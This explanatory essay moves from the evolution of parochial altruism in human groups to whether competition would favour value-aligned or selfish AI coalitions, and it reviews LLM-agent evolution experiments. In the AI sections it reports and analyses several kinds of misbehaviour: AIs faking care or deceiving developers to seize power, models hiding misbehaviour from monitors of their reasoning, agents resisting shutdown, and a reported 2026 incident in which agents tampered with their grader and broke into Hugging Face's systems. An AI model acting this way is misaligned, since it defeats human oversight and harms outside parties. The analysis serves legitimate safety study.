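In a peaceful world, a person loses more by being hostile than by being generous. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share, so she loses about 0.009. A tolerant person who meets a peaceful group gains 0.001 from each of its tolerant members, or up to 0.026, which a hostile person would miss.

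*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) describes a model in which each group meets another every generation. The meeting is more likely to turn hostile if either group has many parochial members. Suppose parochial altruists make up 40% of one group and 20% of the other. A hostile meeting then leads to war 20% of the time, which is the difference between the two shares, so groups with equal shares never go to war. The stronger group wins 60% of these wars, and the rest are draws. In either case, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. A defeat also kills half of the losing group's survivors, and the winners' children take their places.

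Neither trait does well alone. A tolerant altruist's generosity doesn't enlarge her group, because groups in the model can expand only by conquest. A parochial non-altruist gives up trade and provokes wars that he won't fight. Groups with many parochial altruists can take land from their neighbours. As such groups become common, hostility also becomes less of a sacrifice, because nobody trades in a hostile meeting and so a hostile person gives up nothing there. Even so, a parochial altruist would usually leave more children by switching to another type, so he is an altruist in the strict biological sense.

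The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, most people are tolerant non-altruists, parochial altruists make up 4%, and about a quarter of meetings are hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds of people are parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings are hostile. War then kills 3.6% of people per generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles take from archaeology and reports on foragers. The change from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

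People who are generous at home and peaceful abroad are rare in both conditions. This would count against the claim that competition spreads good conduct, but the result depends on what the model leaves out. In the model, a generous group can't attract recruits, and outsiders can't copy it. Groups meet in pairs, so they can't form alliances, and no one punishes a member who provokes a needless war. The model shows that war can link altruism with hostility toward outsiders when conquest is the only way for a group to win, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

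Choi and Bowles also acknowledge that no one has found genes for these traits, and that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2024) states that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the model implausible. A version in which people learn these attitudes is easier to test.

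### The parable of the tribes

Andrew Bard Schmookler came to a similar conclusion from history in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another, all peaceful except one that wants to conquer. It destroys one neighbour and takes its land. It subdues another and reshapes it to serve the conqueror. A third flees to a poor, remote place, and the aggressor absorbs its homeland. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by adopting the organisation or weapons that made the aggressor strong. Schmookler argues that the ways of power spread in every case, and that a single tribe can force all the others into a struggle that none of them can end by choosing peace.

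Schmookler thinks this process is indifferent to human welfare rather than opposed to it. A powerful society needs healthy workers and some public order, so its people may live well as long as their welfare adds to its power. He compares them to dairy cows, which a farmer feeds well until they are worth more as meat.

Japan fits Schmookler's parable closely. Its rulers had kept most foreigners out for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that they open their ports. Japan then built a modern army and navy on foreign models, and by 1895 it had used them to take Taiwan from China. But a country can copy an aggressor's strength without copying its aims. Switzerland has kept a conscript army for two centuries without invading anyone. Schmookler is right that a threatened group must become harder to conquer, but he gives less reason to think that it must start conquering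 others.

He also concedes that conquest often changes the culture of the defeated only a little, especially when the two societies were already much alike, and that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty have spread because people wanted them. The main trends in history have made societies more powerful, but he accepts that this doesn't prove selection for power caused them, since many of the same changes help people reach other goals.

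### Whether conflict makes people kinder to their own side

If rivalry between groups links altruism toward insiders to hostility toward outsiders, people under threat should help their own side more and the other side less. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, tested this among Catholics and Protestants in Belfast. They paid people £5 for answering a survey and then invited 466 of them to donate the money. Each person was offered only one cause: a local Catholic primary school, a local Protestant one, or the charity Save the Children. Of those offered each cause, about 76% gave to a school on their own side, 77% to Save the Children and 52% to a school on the other side.

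People who felt most threatened by the other community had a 20% chance of giving to its school, compared with 64% for those who felt least threatened. But threat made no detectable difference to what people gave their own side. The researchers also dropped stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented charities with names such as CatholicAID. In the most threatened neighbourhoods, people posted about 30% of the letters to the other side's charities, compared with 70% in the least threatened. Again, threat did not increase help for people's own side.

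Riots broke out in December 2012 after the city council voted to stop flying the Union flag every day. For *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (2015), Silva and Mace went back to two neighbourhoods during the riots and again afterwards. Average donations fell by about £1 during the riots. Gifts to people's own schools fell the most, by £1.23, and recovered once the riots ended. Before the riots, the sample was only 49 people, divided among three causes, and the fall in gifts to people's own schools was not quite statistically significant.

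These experiments are good evidence that threat makes people less willing to help outsiders, but weaker evidence against wartime solidarity, because donating to a primary school doesn't help a group fight. Silva and Mace accept that a threat may change only the behaviour that helps people respond to it. Elsewhere, conflict seems to bring people together. In Burundi, those who had suffered most in the civil war were more generous to anonymous members of their community, and Böhm and colleagues consider the general link between conflict and solidarity well established.

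Böhm and colleagues also measured the two parts of parochial altruism, generosity to insiders and bias against outsiders, separately. They asked people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between that member and an outsider. Among German students and the fans of two rival football clubs, people who were more generous to insiders tended to treat insiders and outsiders more equally. However, the fans who spent the most on a contest that hurt the rival fans were both generous to their own side and biased against the other, much like the fighters in the model. People's bias also depended on which outsiders they were dealing with.

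Fear may explain more of the harm to outsiders than loyalty does. In *Parochial reciprocity* (2023), participants could pay to help their own group and could also choose to harm another group at no extra cost. Those who cared more about their own group were no more likely to harm the other. People struck first when they expected an attack, but only if the other group was able to make one. This is hopeful because neighbours can reduce fear, for example by letting each other inspect their weapons.

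Mild favouritism toward compatriots is nearly universal. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano, Sutter and colleagues had 18,411 people decide how much of a sum to keep and how much to send to a partner, who would receive double that amount. People gave more to compatriots than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and hardly varied with the rule of law or religion. Romano and colleagues attribute it to a wish to favour compatriots rather than to harm foreigners, although the most participants could do to harm a partner was to give nothing.

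Hostility varies much more from place to place. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) found that bias among Afrocolombian and Emberá people in Colombia differed between communities and seemed to follow people's views about which group was in greater economic need, rather than group identity itself. Together, these studies suggest that people readily prefer their own group but need a further reason, such as fear or a grievance, to attack another.

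### Cooperation at someone else's expense

People can also harm outsiders without disliking them. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people play a dice game 20 times. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled in private and reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Otherwise, neither received anything.

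Honest pairs would have matched about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time. People who played both roles alone reported one 55% of the time. Some second players lied purely for their partner's sake, as pairs still reported matches in about 42% of rounds when the second player earned €1 whatever happened. Lying also spread within pairs. In the main version, five first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with a third of the other second players.

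The experimenters paid €8.56 per round instead of the €1.16 they would have paid honest players. The partners trusted each other and shared equally, as members of a cooperative group need to do, and they used these habits to take the experimenters' money.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* cites a replication of the main version that found a similar but smaller effect. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) combined data from nearly 11,000 people in 21 kinds of task. People lied more when their partners lied, and more as a task went on. But they lied less when lying hurt a third party, so loyalty to a partner doesn't eliminate concern for outsiders.

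A group may profit from such lies for years. Engineers at Volkswagen worked together to cheat American emissions tests, which let the company sell cars that should have failed. Leib and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths. The deception cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion after regulators exposed it in 2015.

### What a group can gain by restraint

Groups that treat outsiders decently can gain trading partners whom a more ruthless group would drive away. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) looked for signs of this in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage earners in Missouri. In one game, a player divided a day's wage with an anonymous person who had no say in the split. The average gift ranged from 26% to 47% across populations, and gifts were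 larger where households bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or catching it. An increase of 20 percentage points in the share of calories bought was associated with a gift about 3.4 percentage points larger, after allowing for income, wealth, education and other differences.

Christians and Muslims also gave more than followers of local religions, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent, while the link between giving and markets remained. Henrich and colleagues think norms of fairness toward strangers spread because they let people exchange more widely.

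The study supports part of that claim, since it shows that fairness extends further in some societies than in others. But it did not follow any society over time, so it can't rule out that fair-minded people attract more traders. The two players also came from the same population, so the recipient was a stranger but not a member of a rival people. Trade also protects only the people who take part in it. European and African merchants had to keep their word to one another in the Atlantic slave trade, which carried more than 12 million captives from Africa.

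Restraint can also bring recruits. After defeating its Latin neighbours in 338 BCE, Rome made some of them citizens and required others to supply soldiers instead of paying tribute. When Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BCE, many southern allies deserted, but the Latin towns stayed loyal and Rome raised new armies. Sparta admitted very few outsiders, and its male citizens fell from about 8,000 in 480 BCE to little more than 1,000 by 371. The emperor Claudius drew this contrast between Rome and Sparta in 48 CE when he argued for admitting men from Gaul to the Senate.

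Rome was generous mainly to people it had already beaten, and it used the soldiers they supplied to conquer others. It destroyed Carthage in 146 BCE and enslaved the survivors. It offered citizenship to its Italian allies as a whole only after many of them revolted in 91 BCE. Rome is therefore poor evidence that sparing outsiders makes a group stronger, though it is good evidence that absorbing them does.

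Quaker merchants in seventeenth-century England showed customers their restraint by naming one price and keeping to it, at a time when shopkeepers usually haggled. Their founder, George Fox, recalled that customers stayed away at first but returned when they found they could safely send a child to buy for them. Local meetings investigated members' business failures and could expel those at fault. Quakers never made up much more than 1% of the English population, yet Quaker families founded Barclays and Cadbury.

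Honesty probably helped Quakers prosper, but it was not their only advantage. The law kept them out of the English universities and most public offices, which pushed able people into business, and relatives often lent one another money. Expelling bankrupts also made the remaining members look more successful. Despite this prosperity, the number of Quakers in England fell from perhaps 60,000 in the 1680s to about 14,000 in 1860, partly because meetings expelled people who married outsiders.

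Pennsylvania is a harder test because Quakers there governed a colony with armed neighbours. William Penn bought land from the Lenape, and the colony avoided war with its Native neighbours for about 70 years without a regular militia. Peace and religious freedom attracted settlers, and the population grew from about 11,000 in 1690 to about 120,000 in 1750. But most newcomers were not Quakers, and many wanted more land. In 1737 Penn's sons took a large area from the Lenape by fraud. Raids on the frontier began in 1755, and the next year leading Quakers gave up their seats in the assembly rather than vote for war. As in the models of migration, a successful group took in people faster than they learned its rules.

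A reputation for mercy may also shorten a war. In 1945, many German soldiers tried to reach American or British lines before surrendering because they expected worse treatment from the Soviets. But the Mongols got cities to surrender by massacring the inhabitants of cities that resisted. In both cases, the enemy knew that surrender was safer than fighting on. An army can encourage surrender by treating prisoners well or by making resistance terrifying, so restraint is not the only way to gain this advantage.

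### When restraint pays

Whether a group does better to trade or to rob depends partly on how long it expects to deal with its neighbour. Suppose trade brings in 1 unit a year, while robbery would bring in 5 units once and end the trade for good. If the relationship has a probability *q* of lasting from each year to the next, trade is worth 1/(1 − *q*) units in total, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 0.8. Settled neighbours may meet that condition, but an army passing through will not.

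A group has more reason to be honest when other groups can see how it treats its partners. If a group with four trading partners robs one, it takes 5 units from the victim and earns 3 from the others before they hear of it and all four leave. Honest trade with all four is worth 4/(1 − *q*), which is more than those 8 units whenever *q* is above 0.5. But the other partners have no reason to leave if the group keeps its cheating secret, as Volkswagen's engineers hoped to do. In the study of 42 nations, people gave somewhat more to both foreigners and compatriots when they expected their choices to appear online.

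Larger gains from exchange also favor honesty. With a single partner, if trade is worth 3 units a year instead of 1, honesty is the better strategy whenever *q* exceeds 0.4. In North America, European fur traders needed Native hunters and often married into their communities. Farmers wanted the land and had much less need for the people living on it.

Even long and profitable dealings won't restrain a group that can take everything its neighbours have and keep it. The neighbours then need to combine against it, an option Schmookler's parable leaves out. Suppose an aggressor has a strength of 10 and each of its five neighbours a strength of 4. It can beat any one of them, but three together are stronger than it is. If it conquers two of them first and adds their strength to its own, it has 18 against the remaining 12, and they can no longer match it. Each neighbour would also rather let the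 others fight. This is the free-rider problem again, now between groups, and there is usually no higher authority to fine those who don't fight.

Qin's rivals in ancient China repeatedly formed alliances but failed to hold them together, and Qin conquered the last six rival states between 230 and 221 BCE. An alliance may also put another ruthless group in charge. The people of Tlaxcala, whom the Aztecs had fought for decades, joined the Spanish in 1519. Native allies made up most of the army that took the Aztec capital two years later, but Spain then ruled Mexico for three centuries.

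Napoleon defeated several coalitions whose members made peace with him separately. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised not to make a separate peace, and each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field. Napoleon abdicated the next month. The allies let France keep roughly its 1792 borders. They imposed harsher terms after Napoleon's brief return in 1815, but by 1818 they had withdrawn their troops and admitted France to their councils.

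## Whether the process would favour coalitions of value-aligned AI systems

AI systems might one day form coalitions whose members are loyal to each other and restrained toward everyone else. The most promising members would be value-aligned AI systems, whose own goals include human welfare or moral values. A value-aligned system has its own reason to refuse to help with a fraud, whereas a system that only carries out its operator's intentions will help if the operator wants it to. Researchers disagree about whether competition would spread such coalitions or eliminate them.

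### Why selection might favour selfish AIs

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would probably eliminate value-aligned AI systems and favour "selfish" ones, meaning systems that behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whatever their intentions. AI development meets Darwin's conditions for natural selection, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy what sells. Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also commit crimes it is able to hide, so it will tend to earn more and companies will tend to copy it.

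Hendrycks doubts that the usual sources of cooperation would protect people from AIs. Reciprocity works only while each side has something the other wants, and AIs far more capable than humans might want little from us. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another, since they have more in common with each other than with humans or other animals. He thinks group selection would make matters worse because it favours kindness within groups and viciousness between them, as among chimpanzees. Humans would belong to a winning group only if they contributed to it.

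Suppose a group of AIs earns 100 units a year, and human partners would add 5 but use up 20. The AIs would have 85 units to invest in growth if they kept their partners and 100 if they broke away, so AI-only groups would soon be larger than mixed ones. This result depends on the numbers. If the partners added 30 units, perhaps because they owned the power stations, the mixed group would have 110 units and would grow faster.

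*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticised Hendrycks for drawing extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when he could have used a formal model. Lo and Zhao have since built one in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), in which selection can favour AIs that help people, but only under conditions that may not last.

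### Helpful behaviour and helpful motives

Hendrycks, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H, summarised his paper in *AI and Evolution* (2023). A commenter, EJT, replied that the argument overlooks the difference between evolutionary altruism, which concerns effects on fitness, and motivational altruism, which means acting out of concern for another's welfare. A mother who feeds her child out of love is altruistic only in the motivational sense, because the child carries her genes. A babysitter who works long hours purely for money, and has fewer children as a result, shows only evolutionary altruism.

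AIs that are selfish in the evolutionary sense might therefore still care about people. EJT thinks people will probably keep and copy AIs that seem to care about human welfare, and shut down those that don't. Caring would then help an AI spread, much as parents' love for their children helps them pass on their genes.

An uncaring AI could pretend to care. EJT answers that this takes patience, skill at deception and an understanding of its own situation, so developers might be able to remove uncaring AIs before they acquire these abilities. A successful pretender could also cheat whenever it was safe, which seems to give it an advantage over an honest AI. But EJT suggests that an AI that cares about people might also deceive its developers and take over the world, to stop a selfish AI from doing so first.

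AIs that devote all their resources to copying themselves might also outgrow those that use some of their resources to help people. EJT answers that AIs that care about people could match them by also devoting everything to copying, then start helping people once the competition had eased.

These answers explain how caring AIs could survive, but the AIs they describe lack much of what would make them trustworthy. An AI that seizes power for our own good accepts no limits on how it treats outsiders, and we would have only its word for its motives. While every AI puts all its resources into copying itself, those that care about people behave the same as those that don't, so people can't tell them apart by their conduct and selection doesn't favour the caring ones.

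EJT also thinks that Hendrycks underrates group selection. Groups of altruists do well if they can keep out egoists, who can get in by faking altruism or by being born into the group through a mutation. AIs might be unusually good at keeping them out. They could expose fakes by reading one another's source code, and mutants would be rare because AIs have good reason to make sure that any successors they build share their goals.

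Inspection is harder than this suggests. The behaviour of a large AI model depends on billions of numbers set by training, and researchers can only partly work out its goals from them. An AI would also need to check that the code it had read was the code its partner was running. Even two AIs with identical code may behave differently if they have different instructions. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) reports that changing how a task is framed, or what role it suggests, can dramatically change what current models do. Building successors with the same goals may be equally hard, since human developers don't yet have reliable ways to control the goals of the AIs they build.

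Even if inspection worked perfectly, the argument would have a gap, because the altruists in EJT's groups help one another and nothing in the argument requires them to help people.

### Breeding instead of wild competition

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which language models to develop, release and withdraw, so the models don't produce their own successors by competing in the wild. Companies can also try to reject any model that seems selfish or deceitful.

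Developers also borrow freely from one another and make large, planned changes, whereas classic natural selection works mostly through small changes in separate lines of descent. A safety method can therefore pass from one company's models to a rival's without either company going out of business, although a profitable but harmful technique can spread the same way.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. Hendrycks anticipated part of their argument by pointing out that breeders are under pressure themselves. If a company has to choose whichever AI keeps it competitive, its choices may do little more than carry out natural selection.

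Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become safer too. These examples show that competition need not erode safety, but aviation is an especially favourable case because passengers risk their own lives and so avoid careless airlines. Buyers have less reason to care when a product harms someone else, as Volkswagen's cars did, so regulators have to put pressure on the companies. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, since it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works.

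An intelligent AI might also work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without effective action by developers. But breeders can produce concealment by accident. Lo and Zhao cite research from 2025 in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

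Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear that AIs would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without human supervision. Competition for computing power and money could then favour AIs that resist being switched off. Highly intelligent AIs might instead plan their own evolution, acting as their own breeders. Whether that was good for people would depend on the goals the AIs already had.

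### Whether competition could produce kindness again

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 talk, he traced human kindness to fierce competition, much as Darwin did. Anger makes us punish cheats, and even envy helps by turning people against anyone who is becoming too powerful. Cultures then developed ideas such as duty and justice, which they could teach to each generation. Millidge thinks competition among many AIs could produce similar values, especially since AIs trained on human writing already understand ours.

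Selection is likely to favour coalitions of value-aligned AI systems only under certain conditions, one of which is that the AIs have roughly equal power. A coalition can then restrain any member that turns on the rest. The condition fails if one AI becomes stronger than all the others combined, but not if it is only stronger than any one of them. Equality among AIs would not necessarily protect people, because if AIs became far more powerful than humans, they could live as equals among themselves and still treat us as they liked.

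The AIs' dealings must also be positive-sum, meaning that both sides can gain. Humans want many different things, so they can usually find something to trade. An AI that cares only about making paper clips has less to offer one that cares only about making staplers, because both want all the available steel. Humans would face a similar problem if AIs no longer wanted anything from them.

Reputation works only if AIs meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. They could remember much better than people do, because they could keep complete records. But an AI that merges with another or starts again under a new name can escape its record. If one of a thousand copies cheats, its partners have to decide whether to blame the other 999. Perrault and Wilder add that an AI may have little reason to protect its reputation if it doesn't care what happens to its continuations.

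The last condition is limited computing power. People follow simple rules such as "don't steal" partly because it is hard to work out when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could make this calculation in every case might keep its promises for years and then break them at the most advantageous moment. Millidge thinks such AIs might still cooperate a great deal, perhaps permanently, but their cooperation would come from calculation rather than from anything we would normally call values. Perfect monitoring could have a similar effect, because AIs that can't cheat would cooperate even without values.

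Millidge gives good reasons to expect cooperation among AIs, but his human evidence also suggests that groups that cooperate internally may attack outsiders. The Turkana have roughly equal power among themselves and know one another's reputations, yet they raid their neighbours. Competition produced both their loyalty and their raids, so we can't expect it to produce loyalty without aggression among AIs.

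He advises making sure that as many AIs as possible share good values from the start, so that they can band together against any that don't. Their values can differ, as long as they overlap enough to be good for people. This is a reasonable plan, but the coalition would win because developers had given it a majority, not because good values had made its members more competitive.

### The four steps among AIs

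AIs differ from people at each of the four steps in the argument that norm-bound groups win.

| Step | Human groups | AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members follow the rules | Approval, reputation and punishment restrain free riders | Copies may share goals from the start, and inspection may expose cheats |
| Groups stay different | Customs differ only partly between neighbours | Differences can be total, but developers copy one another |
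| Rules affect success | Numbers, weapons and disease also matter | Computing power, technical skill and luck also matter |
| Success spreads the rules | Conquest, growth, migration and imitation | Developers and customers choose what to copy, unless AIs copy themselves |

If every member of a coalition is a copy with the same goals and instructions, there is no selfish type to spread within it. F_ST is 1 between a coalition of cooperating copies and a coalition of free-riding ones. The threshold for cooperation, *b* × F_ST > *c*, then becomes *b* > *c*, so a sacrifice can spread whenever its benefit is larger than the sacrifice itself. Among the four herding peoples in Kenya, the benefit had to be 5 to 11 times the sacrifice. Copying therefore largely solves the problem that Williams and Maynard Smith raised. The problem returns if customers build teams from several companies' models, because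 those models have different goals.

Identical copies also share weaknesses. An instruction that tricks one copy into breaking the rules will probably work on the others, whereas a bribe that corrupts one soldier may not tempt another. Lo and Zhao point out that a failure in shared code or computers can bring down every copy at once.

Inspection may take less effort than human policing, but even a small error rate would matter in a large coalition. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 members are egoists, and a test catches 99% of egoists but wrongly flags 1% of loyal members. The test would flag about 10 egoists and 100 loyal members, so roughly nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. Unless the coalition investigated further before expelling anyone, it would repeat the mistake of players in the sixteen-city study who punished the people contributing most.

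Keeping coalitions different from one another may be harder than keeping the members of each one alike. Companies copy successful features from their rivals, and they can train a new model on another company's outputs. If a value-aligned coalition's rules make it more productive, a rival may copy those rules without adopting the coalition's concern for people.

The small number of coalitions would also make success a poor guide to the quality of their rules. Suppose one coalition has a 10% chance of collapsing each year and another has a 20% chance. The safer coalition still has a 29% chance of collapsing first. Such luck would largely average out across hundreds of New Guinea clans, but only a few companies build the most capable AIs. One coalition may also win because its developer could afford more computers, just as some human groups won because they had more horses.

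If an AI coalition succeeds, its rules could spread very quickly. The estimate for New Guinea is that a useful custom takes roughly 20 to 40 human generations to spread through war. Lo and Zhao put an AI generation, one cycle of training and release, at between three months and a year. At that pace, 20 to 40 generations would take between 5 and 40 years, and direct copying could be even faster.

Unlike an exact copy, a newly trained model does not inherit everything. Developers may change its goals by accident, or on purpose to attract customers. This kind of evolution also makes it hard to tell why behaviour changed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that in one earlier experiment, a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies could have produced changes that looked like the result of selection.

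As long as people decide which AIs to copy, competition favours whatever those people reward. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this by having users imitate others whose AI assistants perform well. If users look only at their own results, an assistant that gets them a better deal by cheating a stranger will spread.

### Cohesion works for any goal

AIs with bad goals can also have all the advantages of copying and inspection. A coalition devoted to making paper clips, like one devoted to human welfare, can consist of loyal copies that inspect one another, expel cheats and build successors with the same goal. Punishment can stabilise almost any rule, and inspection can likewise enforce a rule against helping people as easily as a rule in favour of it.

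Caring about people may even be a handicap. Suppose the two coalitions are equally cohesive, but the paper-clip coalition reinvests everything it earns and grows by 20% a year, while the value-aligned coalition spends a tenth of its earnings on people and grows by 18%. If they start at the same size, the paper-clip coalition will be 2.3 times as large after 50 years.

Members of a coalition can cooperate without caring about one another. Computer scientists have shown that two purely selfish programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In the simplest version of this method, known as program equilibrium, each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise cheats. Neither gains by switching to a program that always cheats, because the other would detect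 the difference and cheat too. More flexible AIs might sign contracts and put up money that they would lose by breaking them.

Perrault and Wilder distinguish AIs that value their group's success for its own sake from AIs that cooperate because their goals happen to match. The two kinds may behave identically until the interests of group members conflict. If researchers reward one copy of an AI for another copy's failure, an AI that cares about its group should keep helping the other copy, while an AI that was only pursuing a shared goal should stop. Neither result would show that the AI cares about people.

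A recent incident shows how cooperation among AIs can harm outsiders. Lo and Zhao report that OpenAI was testing the abilities of about 1,200 AI agents in 2026 when many of them began trying to fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents seemed to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. Perrault and Wilder say the public evidence makes it hard to tell whether these agents valued the group itself or had other reasons to help, but the intrusion harmed Hugging Face in either case.

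Hendrycks suggested that AIs with different goals, helped by people, could form coalitions against any AI that tried to seize power. He acknowledged that this plan fails if one AI becomes stronger than all the rest, and that it could be catastrophic if the members agreed to act against people. Members of such a coalition have a clear reason to protect one another from domination by a single AI, but they would need a further reason to protect people.

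### What could make helping people pay

People can supply that reason if they control something AIs need and give more of it to the ones that help them. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI can use some of its resources to help people or use them all to copy itself. Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a family of AIs, and people can restore the ones they trust. Helping people therefore slows a family's growth in normal times but improves its chances of recovering from a failure.

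Suppose such failures occur in 2% of AI generations and helping uses 5% of an AI's resources. If people restore only helpful AIs, and no AI can recover without them, selection favours a family whose members help 40% of the time. The favoured rate of helping falls to 28% if people judge correctly whether an AI is helpful 90% of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 78%. At 90% accuracy, it also falls to zero once AIs can restore themselves about 23% as well as people can.

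These figures assume that the copies choose independently. If they all act alike, the family must either always help or never help. By the same formulas, never helping does better when people judge correctly 90% of the time, but always helping does better at 93%. A small improvement in human judgement could therefore change the behaviour of an entire coalition.

Regular business is a stronger incentive than rescue after a rare failure. With 90% accuracy, extra business worth 6.25% of an AI's normal yield would make up for the resources it spends on helping, so selection would favour AIs that always help. In the two-coalition example, customers who preferred the value-aligned coalition could similarly make up for its slower growth.

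For selection to favour helpful AIs, the reward for helping has to go specifically to them. If AIs make people healthier and people respond by building power stations that every AI can use, selfish AIs benefit as much as the ones that helped. Human prosperity alone therefore doesn't favour helpful AIs, even if all AIs depend on it.

People may also leave the checking to others, because a customer who investigates an AI's conduct spends time and money, but everyone benefits if AIs behave better as a result. Lo and Zhao find that when everyone shares these benefits equally, selection favours people who don't check. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, and governments could reduce it by using taxes to pay inspectors.

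Lo and Zhao find that when inspectors make mistakes, weak penalties fail to discourage selfish behaviour, but very strong ones can make faking or evasion more attractive than real compliance. Good behaviour that depended on restrictions gradually disappears once people lift them.

Legal standing could provide a longer-lasting incentive. Courts might let an AI coalition own property and enforce its contracts as long as it treated people well. A coalition that relied on banks and courts would then lose a great deal by harming people. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit our power to decide which AIs spread. Standing that a court can withdraw would partly meet his objection, though a wealthy coalition might lobby to make it permanent.

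Competition among human groups could also help. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who choose between AI that complements their work and AI that replaces it. In a single well-mixed population, AI that replaces their work takes over. But when everyone uses it, people's ideas become less varied and their culture improves more slowly. If people live in separate groups, selection between groups can favour AI that complements their work. The model covers how people use AI and does not address AI's own goals. The groups may also not stay very different if the same few companies sell AI to all of them.

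All these incentives reward helpful behaviour, whatever the motive, so while they last, an AI that helps people only for money can do as well as one that cares about them. The incentives may also weaken. In Lo and Zhao's model, a growing number of AIs has to share a limited supply of human support, so each has less reason to earn it. Even if selection still favours some help, that help may not be enough for people to survive.

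Real concern for people would matter most once helping them was no longer rewarded. A value-aligned coalition that had passed its goals on accurately would keep helping, even though this slowed its growth. If it grew by 18% a year, a paper-clip coalition a tenth of its size growing by 20% would need about 137 years to catch up, which might give the larger coalition time to restrain it. But the value-aligned coalition would probably have this lead only if developers and customers had favoured it while AIs still depended on them.

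## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Hendrycks expected competition to make AI systems selfish, while Millidge thought it might make them kind. Researchers have begun to test such predictions by having language model agents play games for points and letting the most successful ones spread. In most of these experiments, the models stay fixed, and only their strategies or prompts (the written instructions they receive) change from one generation to the next.

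### Cooperation over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs. One agent in each pair could give away some of its units, and its partner received twice as many. No two agents met more than once, so the giver could not expect its partner to repay it, but it could see how that partner had treated others. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them for a new game. The experiment ran for ten generations.

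The outcome depended on the model. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more over the generations and earned more. Agents running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o trusted one another less over time. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude groups earned more as a result. Results also varied between groups running on the same model, partly because of the strategies they happened to start with.

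The Claude result is striking because the selection rule worked against generosity. Members of a group competed with one another for six places, so an agent that kept its units while the rest gave theirs away would have been among the richest. Claude's strategies made it harder to get rich this way by giving less to free riders, and some also considered how a free rider's earlier partners had behaved. The Claude groups did far better than the GPT-4o groups, but this did not help them spread because the groups never competed with each other.

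The rise may also come from a bias in how new agents write their strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* used a control to measure this kind of bias. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a different prompt, solved problems with five-digit numbers for 100 units per answer. One market fined them 500 units for each mistake. Another had no penalty for mistakes but charged 1 unit per token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. The control had no money, and the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

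Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. In the control, it rose from 38% to 67%, although nothing rewarded accuracy. That rise could be due to chance, since there were only ten runs. But it was about half as large as the rise in the market that fined mistakes. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation in their Claude groups came from selection.

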